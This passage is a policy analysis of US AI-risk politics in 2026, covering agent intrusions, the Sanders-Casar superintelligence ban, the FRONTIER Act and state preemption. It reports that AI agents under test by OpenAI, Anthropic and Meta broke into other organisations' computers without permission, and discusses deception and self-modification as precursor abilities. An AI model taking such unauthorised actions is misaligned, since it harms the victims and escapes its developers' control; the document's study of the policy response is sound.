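Having more groups would not remove the suspicion about motives either if most of their money came from people who made their fortunes at Anthropic or OpenAI. Those donors would have good reasons to pay for audits, testing and clearer federal rules. They may be less willing to fund PauseAI or ControlAI, which want their former employers to stop building more powerful systems.

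## July to October 2026: AI agent incidents, a resignation and a surge of attention

The largest rise in attention to AI risk in 2026 followed a series of incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers. An Anthropic employee then resigned with a public warning. Donors played little part in the rise in attention. Advocacy groups had spent three years telling legislators to expect trouble. How and in what order voters, legislators and advocates reacted is the best evidence so far on whether the groups helped to open a policy window or only used one.

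### Eleven weeks in 2026

- On 11 July, agents that OpenAI was testing began an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.
- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission during tests. Meta also acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).
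- In August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led dozens of lawmakers in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic. He later complained that the companies had not answered most of his questions, as the progressive news site Common Dreams reported.
- On 3 September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a bill to ban superintelligence.
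- On about 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that those working on superintelligence think it "could kill us all" before 2030.
- On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to pace their advances. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him.
- On 14 September, President Trump rejected further regulation and dismissed the warnings as a "hoax", according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*.
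- On 23 September, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and employees of several AI companies endorsed it.

The bill's announcement came several days before Coxon's warning, so the warning cannot have prompted it.

### Applying the definition of a focusing event

The table sets each event against Birkland's criteria, the last of which is that officials and the public learn of it together.

| Event | Sudden and rare | Harm | Definable community | Learned of together |
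|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Yes | A real break-in that suggested worse was possible | Barely; the victim was a technology company | Yes, though OpenAI's part emerged later |
| Anthropic and Meta disclosures | Less so after the first case | Further break-ins | Barely | Yes, but the companies knew first |
| Coxon's resignation | Sudden, though others had left AI companies with warnings | None; a prediction of harm | No; the warning concerned everyone | Yes |
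| Executives' calls for a slower pace | Yes | None | No | Yes |

The Hugging Face intrusion comes closest, but it had no victims whom a politician would need to satisfy. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Alaska's senators had to answer to people who lived on the oiled coast. Few members of Congress are likely to have had many constituents who were hurt by the intrusion.

The later disclosures worked more like Kingdon's indicators. One intrusion might have been a single company's mistake, but similar incidents at three leading developers were harder to explain that way. DeLeo and colleagues cited evidence that an accumulation of events does more to open a policy window than a single event, and Congress's behaviour fits that evidence. Casar first responded with a letter asking for information. By the time he announced a bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*,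 from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, could cite incidents at all three companies.

Coxon's resignation was a focusing event only in Kingdon's looser sense, which includes powerful symbols. It did no damage and revealed no new fact about any AI system. People learned from it that someone who had helped to build the technology was frightened enough to leave. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google had a similar effect in 2023, but Coxon spoke after a summer of break-ins, when his warning was easier to believe.

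### A jump in salience

David Shor, a Democratic pollster, tracks how important voters consider 39 different issues. In September he reported, in posts reproduced on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog TheZvi, that the importance voters gave to AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. When Adam Kovacevich, the founder of the trade group Chamber of Progress, asked where AI now ranked, Shor answered that it was 22nd of 39, about level with crime.

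AI had become important to voters very quickly, but it still ranked behind 21 other issues. Politicians who noticed only how quickly it rose would have overestimated how many votes depended on AI. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the safety groups, also judged that salience "for now remains low".

Shor's "previous year" included the Hugging Face intrusion, the event that best fitted Birkland's definition. If his week was the one after Coxon resigned, as Mowshowitz's account suggests, the resignation did more to raise public attention than the intrusion, even though it fitted the definition poorly. One reason may be that a frightened insider makes a simpler story than a security breach at a company most voters have never heard of. But Coxon's warning, Amodei's essay and Trump's reply all came within about a week, and a poll cannot separate their effects.

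Casar's letter and two House bills came after the break-ins and before the resignation. The break-ins apparently alarmed some members of Congress, while most voters paid little attention until the events of September. This fits Kingdon's view that officials learn about many problems through channels that ordinary voters do not follow.

### Support for regulation was high already

Public support for strict rules had been high long before these events. In 2023, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's first poll found that a large majority supported slower development. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, a poll released with the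 statement found that 30% of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% thought developers should proceed only after confirming they could control it.

On 14 September 2026, in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar cited a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, which found that about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25% opposed one. Casar was promoting his own bill, and the think tank shares his politics, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The questions in the three polls differ too much to show a trend, but the polls do show that most people favoured limits before the summer's incidents. The incidents therefore probably had more effect on how much people cared than on what they wanted.

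Shor reported that large majorities in both parties still supported immediate government action after hearing about the risk from China. House Speaker Mike Johnson had used that risk to argue against acting. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Johnson supported guardrails but thought companies should police safety themselves. The poll suggests that his argument did not persuade most voters, though survey answers don't show how they would react to a real campaign against a bill.

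People who worry about AI also worry about different things. In Shor's survey, 80% thought widespread job losses were likely within ten years, and 64% thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found that 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier. House leaders, who opposed a moratorium on AI development, had scheduled a vote on protecting households from the energy costs of data centres. A legislator could reasonably respond to growing public attention to AI with a bill about electricity prices.

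### What the ban would do

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get the department's approval before releasing it.

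An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could lose the right to exist, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also have to seek agreements to prevent other countries from building superintelligence, and could use export controls for the same purpose.

#### Two definitions in three weeks

The definition of superintelligence changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* described a system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, that might have covered models already on sale. The same day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's newest model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning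 AI that equals people at most intellectual work.

By 23 September the sponsors wanted to ban AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, according to their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The ban still covered systems able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government, but the release no longer mentioned systems that someone could easily modify. These narrower terms made the ban easier to defend, because a company could not as easily argue that it outlawed its existing products.

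The pause remained very broad. According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), it would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a tenth of the threshold in the state laws of California, New York and Illinois. GPT-4 probably exceeded 10^25 operations in 2023. Since Congress would have to create and staff a department before the pause could end, even a temporary halt might last for years.

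The bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar told reporters that the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human input. Regulators could look for these abilities before a system surpassed humans in general. But chatbots can already deceive people in some circumstances, so the rules would have to set a threshold for deception.

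#### Who endorsed it

Several AI company employees signed a statement supporting the bill. One of them, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Employees had also disagreed with their companies over SB 1047 in 2024, but this bill would stop much of the signatories' own work, which SB 1047 would not have done.

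Support among advocacy groups was less solid. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had campaigned for an enforceable agreement between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. As in Britain, some people who agreed that superintelligence was dangerous did not want to prohibit it.

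The bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that Casar said it should be a priority for Democrats if they won both chambers in November, and that Sanders wanted candidates to discuss it at once. The sponsors were therefore trying to set the agenda for the next Congress and the 2028 presidential election at least as much as to pass a law that autumn.

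### A milder bill on the same day

On 3 September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish voluntary guidance on how organisations can deploy AI agents safely.

The Stop Rogue AI Act responded more directly to the July incidents, in which agents had escaped from their tests and broken into computers, because it dealt with the safe use of agents. It also had a sponsor from each party and required little of companies, and legislators could support it without believing that AI might cause human extinction. But the bill would not have given a company that had failed to contain its agents under its own rules any new legal reason to do better.

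The two bills linked the intrusions to different problems. Gottheimer and Lawler treated them as a fault in how organisations use agents, while Sanders and Casar treated them as early evidence that developers were losing control of their systems and could lose it completely. The incidents could support either interpretation. In Knaggård's terms, legislators needed a frame before they could connect the incidents to a solution, and people who had been warning about superintelligence already had one.

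### ControlAI's part in the American bill

ControlAI, the British group that wrote Alex Sobel's bill for the UK Parliament, also contributed to the American one. TIME reported on 8 September that the group "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one". Wired reported the next day that ControlAI's US division, under Connor Leahy, had "provided input". *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (sayerji, 2026) quotes both reports. This newsletter is hostile to ControlAI and at first claimed that the group had drafted both bills, but sayerji corrected the claim in November.

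"Provided input" could mean one phone call or several rewritten clauses. ControlAI's founder, Miotti, wrote that the group had shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties over the preceding months. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he wrote that the draft would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue, and he dismissed "pacing" as no answer to the threat of extinction. The Sanders and Casar bill departs from ControlAI's proposal on one of its most important choices, because it pauses advanced AI generally as well as banning superintelligence.

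The wording of the bills is a little more evidence that ControlAI influenced the American one. Both the British and the American bills restrict "precursors" and treat the power to defeat a government as a mark of superintelligence. However, ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* applies "precursors" to measurable inputs to development, while the American bill applies it to what a system can do. ControlAI may have contributed these concepts, but other people in AI safety use them too. A draft of the American bill from before the group's involvement would be stronger evidence than these similarities.

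The newsletter argues that the ban would benefit Anthropic, since ControlAI's backer Jaan Tallinn led that company's first large funding round. The phrase about systems that someone could "easily" modify would have been hardest on developers who let outsiders modify their models, which Anthropic does not. But the argument is weak as an account of the bill's purpose, because the pause would also stop Anthropic's development of advanced models, and the sponsors had left that phrase out of their summary by 23 September.

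The newsletter's point about disclosure is stronger. It found that neither sponsor disclosed in press materials who had written the text, although Sobel thanked ControlAI in the Commons. In California, committee staff name a bill's outside sponsors in their published analyses. Congress has no such custom, and Sanders did not disclose in his announcement that an advocacy group had been consulted.

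### The groups as users of a window

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill humanity. Soares told the magazine Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. When he went to Washington in September to see one representative, about six members came in and asked questions such as how much time was left. It seemed to him to be the first time they had asked.

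This strongly supports the view that groups mostly wait for windows of opportunity. If years of advocacy had prepared those members, they would not have needed such basic answers. Soares also had little reason to play down his earlier influence. But the book gave them someone to ask, and he could answer at once because he had worked on the subject for years.

A Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI around the end of September. Witnesses included the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. An observer who posts as Tenobrus reported on TheZvi that most senators knew details of several incidents and that one asked whether Congress should make recursive self-improvement illegal. The observer was plainly delighted, and senators who attend such a hearing are not typical of the Senate. Even so, this differs considerably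 from 2023, when Senator Richard Blumenthal took Sam Altman's warning about superhuman AI to be about jobs.

The incidents also gave advocacy groups a reason to go to court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which had reportedly received one of OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025, sued the company over the Hugging Face intrusion. Under existing law, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

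#### Coxon's warning

Published accounts do not credit any advocacy group with arranging Coxon's resignation or first publicising it. According to Mowshowitz, Coxon's own post spread very widely. Miotti took it up the following week, calling the public outcry "a prime opportunity" for governments to begin prohibiting superintelligence. His response very closely fits Kingdon's account of how policy entrepreneurs behave.

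Miotti also noted that more than 70 British parliamentarians signed a letter supporting the UK ban within three days of Coxon's warning. The letter also came three days after Sobel introduced his bill, so its timing doesn't show whether the warning or the bill prompted them to sign. ControlAI had already briefed some politicians, and the warning may have persuaded some of them to go further, but the group could not have gathered 70 names so quickly from people who had never heard of the subject.

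Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews about existential risk with other current and former AI company employees. Most were former employees, which Mowshowitz attributes to companies discouraging their staff from speaking. He sees this as evidence against the claim that the warnings are marketing, since a company that wanted to spread fear would have no reason to keep its employees quiet.

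### The groups as makers of a window

The best evidence for a larger role concerns Casar. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had convinced Casar of the danger before the summer's events. Mowshowitz supports the book's cause and would like this account to be true, but it is plausible. A legislator who already thought developers might lose control of AI would have seen the Hugging Face intrusion as confirmation, while one who had never considered the idea might have seen only a cybersecurity failure.

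The book also reached Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, who developed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in consultation with Soares. In a statement, his office cited the book's title as a summary of the danger. The statement also said that a future pause was unlikely, which suggests that it predates the September calls for one. Sherman proposed research and threat assessment rather than a ban like Casar's, so the book's readers in Congress did not all favor the same policy.

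Sanders had already introduced a bill in June to tax the largest AI companies' stock and put the proceeds in a public fund. His main concern in that bill was who would profit from AI. By September he was saying that the technology itself might escape human control, though he still blamed a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs". The incidents and the people who explained them may both have contributed to that change, but he has not said publicly which mattered more.

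FLI had also prepared before the events. In March it issued 33 principles for a "pro-human" movement, including that humans must remain in charge of AI. On 15 September it held an assembly in Washington for nearly 300 people. Speakers included Sanders, Steve Bannon and Casar, and Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists several other members of Congress and the heads of two large labour organisations as scheduled speakers. FLI is unlikely to have assembled those speakers in the week after Coxon resigned, and Bannon had signed its statement against superintelligence eleven months earlier.

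The assembly's speakers shared a stage but had different aims. Sanders wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories and stop exchanges of technology. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) reported that Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, spoke about unemployment and the dignity of work. A similar coalition had defeated the federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, when members only had to agree on what they opposed, but the speakers had not yet found a law they all wanted.

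The companies' position also changed, though advocates had not arranged this. Company support had seemed to help governors sign state laws, and now the heads of three leading developers wanted a slower pace. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute compared them to AT&T, which had sought regulation in 1913 and gained a long monopoly. Mark MacCarthy, who studies antitrust policy at Georgetown University, thought the comparison was inaccurate and wanted mandatory safety tests. Neither the executives nor the incidents swayed Trump. On 22 September he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", apparently using the word as a new name for AI in general, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

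#### Weighing the two views

The surge in public attention supports the view that advocacy groups cannot create a policy window alone. Voters had favoured slower AI development since at least 2023 but had not ranked AI highly as an issue. Years of briefings had not led to the rush of meetings that Soares described, which came only after real break-ins and a dramatic warning. Without those events, a ban on superintelligence would probably still have lacked a prominent sponsor in Congress.

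Legislators' responses partly support the opposite view. The two House bills of 3 September allow a rough comparison, because members of the same chamber were responding to the same incidents on the same day. Casar, who had reportedly read the book, wanted to ban superintelligence, while the sponsors of the other bill wanted voluntary guidance on agents. He is also a progressive who distrusts large companies, so he might have written the stronger bill anyway. But a break-in at Hugging Face does not lead directly to a ban on superintelligence. Someone had to make the argument for one, and advocates had been doing so for years.

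Even without the advocacy groups, Congress would almost certainly have held hearings and demanded answers from OpenAI, and members would probably also have proposed something like the Stop Rogue AI Act. A bill to ban superintelligence would have been much less likely to appear within two months of the first intrusion. The groups had less effect on how much attention the incidents received than on what some legislators thought the problem was.

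These events did not open a decision window. Johnson opposed quick legislation, and Brett Guthrie, whose committee had approved the ban on state AI laws in 2025, agreed with Trump that limits would help China. After eleven weeks of alarming news, supporters of legislation still needed a majority, a Speaker willing to hold a vote and a president willing to sign.

### Whether preceding events help predict a law

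*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can forecast policy, and is only slightly relevant to this question. It contains 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents, mostly about AI. In one test, a model received the text of a proposal and was asked whether it would be adopted. In another, the model also received a dated list of events that preceded the proposal.

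They scored the forecasts by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of adopted measures and the share of failed measures that a forecaster predicts correctly. If ten measures out of a hundred pass, someone who always predicts failure is right 90% of the time but scores 0.50. The model scored 0.80 with the text alone and 0.89 with the preceding events.

This is weaker evidence for policy windows than it appears, because a much simpler method that used only the jurisdiction, such as Congress or a particular state, scored 0.86. The list of events improved on the text by 0.09 but on this simpler method by only 0.03. Le and colleagues also found too few recent failures to run a test in which the model could not have learned the outcomes during training.

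Even a larger improvement would not show that events cause laws to pass. Leaders who care about AI may bring their legislature both more news coverage and more successful bills. The result also does not separate accidents from other developments that came before a bill, so it cannot show whether a window opened by itself or because advocates had worked to open it. The researchers have recorded forecasts for 68 pending measures, which they will score after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. That will be a cleaner test because nobody knew the outcomes when the model made its predictions.

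The same researchers' count of past bills may be more informative about the superintelligence ban than the model. Of 558 AI-related bills in the six most recent Congresses, 14 became law, or about one in forty. The Senate and House versions of the ban, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were both still in committee after Democrats won control of the next Congress in November. If they are still there on 3 January, Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce them.

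## May to December 2026: the contest over a federal framework

A narrower AI safety bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was more likely to pass Congress in 2026 than Sanders and Casar's ban. They proposed national safety rules for the largest developers in exchange for overriding some state laws. They rewrote the bill in July, and Trahan outlined another version after the November election. Neither chamber had voted on the bill by the start of December.

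### Conservatives ask for mandatory tests

In May, before the bill appeared, the group Humans First asked President Trump in an open letter to order safety tests of frontier models before their release. The signatories listed in The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* include Steve Bannon, the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer and dozens of pastors and local organisers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also signed. The letter compared AI to nuclear material and aircraft, which the government already inspects.

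Around the start of June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The coalition had asked for mandatory reviews. An executive order was an attractive request for a small coalition because it needs no majority in Congress, but its success depended on a president who disliked binding rules.

### The June draft

On 4 June, Obernolte, Trahan and two more members of each party published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its safety rules would cover companies that had trained a frontier model and earned more than $500 million a year. These companies would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they were following it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the maximum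 penalty as $1 million per violation per day. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

In exchange, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found no difference in the draft's text between this and preemption.

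On catastrophic risk alone, this was a reasonable exchange for the safety groups. Illinois would require one audit a year from 2028, and the other two states required none. But the federal audits would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Most groups objected to the preemption anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had started advertising against it in Massachusetts before the draft was released. Its president, Brad Carson, said the bill would turn the floor under state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". Steinhauser praised the bill's attention to loss of control but opposed its preemption clause.

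Demand Progress, which had organised similar letters in 2025, gathered more than 130 groups to sign a letter opposing the draft. The signatories named in Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* include the service employees' union, Common Cause and the Center for Biological Diversity, none of which works mainly on catastrophic risk. The groups repeated the 2025 argument that state laws rarely conflict, and added that states had deliberately kept them consistent.

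The draft left states free to regulate how people use AI, so Demand Progress overstated its case when it called the draft a ban on state laws against harms such as deepfakes. The better objection concerned the word "development", which the draft defined as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If a state required companies to train chatbots not to encourage suicide, a company could argue that training happens before deployment, so the federal law overrode the requirement. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted in a letter of 16 June that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court".

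Trahan was probably hurt most by the rejection from fellow Democrats. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Two software and technology trade associations supported the draft. Five days after its publication, Trahan was telling reporters she was open to changes.

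### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties, each added to the one below:

- Every company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents.
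- Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of whether they do.
- Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also give a licensed outside body continuing access to their records. That body would judge whether their precautions are good enough.

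No state law has an equivalent of the third tier, which partly addresses Josephine Schwab's objection to audits of companies' own promises. But its standard is loose, because precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The act would also require a company to report the theft of a model even if nobody had yet used the stolen model to cause harm, which the Illinois law does not require. The secretary of commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for 90 days at a time. A secretary who shared Trump's views might never use that power, and the act would bar other federal officials from restricting a model on the same grounds.

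The preemption clause was much narrower than in June. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", Trahan's summary names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

Several groups responded favorably to the bill. In Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had co-written the analysis of the 2025 moratorium's loopholes, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode found it "meaningfully better" than the June draft but said important issues remained. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Anton Leicht thought the bill "worth going for".

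Sponsors naturally leave a bill's critics out of their press releases, and neither ARI nor Demand Progress appears in this one. Encode and ARI still agreed on what to ask for next. On 16 September both signed a letter to the Senate from twenty organisations, published by ARI (2026), which called for safety standards set by government, compulsory independent audits, and federal minimum requirements that states could exceed. FLI, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed.

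### Why the bill stalled

The FRONTIER Act was ready when the Hugging Face intrusion became public. Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, used the intrusion to press for a committee vote in September and for added language on containing AI agents (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The committee did not act before the House left Washington.

Jurisdiction was one obstacle. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the June draft would have gone to as many as eight committees if filed as a single bill. The sponsors therefore divided it. Eleven bills on subjects such as research and education cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules were with the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

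The calendar was another obstacle. On 15 September, ten representatives, including Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. Speaker Mike Johnson had just told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write such rules than the people building the technology. He then cancelled a day of votes, so the midterm recess began early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

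House leaders did bring a modest bill about AI's effect on electricity costs to a vote. On 16 September the House voted 417 to 3 to have state regulators consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked the bill on a vote of 57 to 43, three short of the 60 it needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

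### Trahan proposes a floor

On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Trahan published an outline that replaced the act's preemption clause with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. If Congress set a 15-day deadline, as in the June draft, ordinary preemption could override New York's deadline, but floor preemption would preserve it.

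| Version | Main duties on developers | State laws it would displace |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, 4 June | Safety plans, incident reports and audits every six months for companies earning over $500 million | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Reports from all frontier developers; plans and yearly audits for large ones; continuing outside assessment of the very largest | Duties on developers covering risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
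| Trahan's outline, 19 November | Wider incident reporting; disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models | Only those weaker than the federal rules |

A floor is easy to apply to deadlines and fines, but harder to apply when two laws take different approaches. A state might require a yearly audit by a firm with no financial ties to the developer, while federal law required constant assessment by a licensed body that the developer paid. Judges would have to decide which was more protective. Broadband Breakfast also asks whether a floor would leave companies with the same patchwork of state laws they have now. It largely would, since any state could still add requirements. But Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC argued that the federal law could serve as a common standard if Congress matched the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption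 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had published only an outline, and the existing bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January.

### Pressure from groups or the election

The two rewrites probably have different explanations. The first came in July, more than three months before anyone voted, so the election result cannot account for it. It followed seven weeks of criticism of the same clause that the sponsors narrowed. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. The text also moved in the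 direction the critics wanted, which is better evidence of their influence than thanks that politicians routinely give. The Hugging Face intrusion became public only a week before the bill, probably too late to have caused most of the rewrite.

It is harder to credit the groups with the November change. They had asked for a federal floor in September, after the summer's incidents, but Trahan did not publicly offer one until after the election. As a member of the minority, she had needed a Republican partner to get a hearing. From January, Democrats would control the committee and the House floor, and the colleagues who had refused to discuss her June draft would matter more than Obernolte.

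The groups helped make a floor the obvious alternative. Without them, Democrats would still have heard from unions, state legislators and attorneys general who disliked preemption, so some protection for state laws was likely once the party won the House. A draft of Trahan's outline from before 3 November would be the best evidence that the groups had already persuaded her.

Leicht had described ARI's refusal to compromise in June as a bet on better terms later. On paper, ARI has won that bet. But Republican leaders and technology companies mainly wanted a federal bill to override state laws. A version that does little of that may be better for the safety groups and also harder to pass.

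### The new Congress

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, against 173 for Republicans with three undecided, and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures restricting data centres, many of the 56% may have been thinking about power bills or a nearby building site. Even Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants strict AI laws, placed AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash against Republicans.

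On the day Trahan released her outline, Democratic Representatives George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is an informal group of legislators and cannot approve bills. This one plans to promote legislation from both parties and to bring in developers, officials and independent experts after an AI incident so that members quickly learn what happened. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans. A small advocacy group with technical staff could be useful to the caucus because caucus members have already said they want outside advice.

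Democrats have not settled which committees will write AI bills. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, declined to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint House-Senate committee. He lost the party leadership race to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not taken a position. If the existing committees keep jurisdiction over AI, a broad bill could again need the approval of several chairs.

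They will also have many bills to choose from. Ted Lieu wants companies to be able to shut down their systems if the federal government orders it. Ro Khanna plans to propose halting models capable of self-improvement until safeguards exist. Scott Wiener, now a representative-elect, wants independently verified safety standards. Kingdon thought policy windows could close because supporters had no single proposal to back, and Democrats may have that problem in 2027.

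### The votes needed

A bill that one senator is determined to delay needs 60 votes to end debate. If the president vetoes it, both chambers need two-thirds of the members voting, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone takes part. If every Democrat votes in favor, the number of Republicans needed is:

To end a filibuster: 60 − 56 = 4 senators

To override a veto in the Senate: 67 − 56 = 11 senators

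To override a veto in the House: 290 − 259 = 31 representatives

Each Democrat who votes no raises the number by one, and each undecided House seat that goes to a Democrat lowers the last figure by one. The Senate is proportionally harder, because 11 is a quarter of its Republicans, while 31 is less than a fifth of House Republicans.

Supporters could plausibly win over four Republican senators. Wiblin names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as leading the push to act on AI, though they may not all support the same bill. It would be very hard to find eleven for any bill the president strongly opposed. In the House, even if all seven Republicans who founded the caucus returned and voted to override a veto, supporters would need 24 more.

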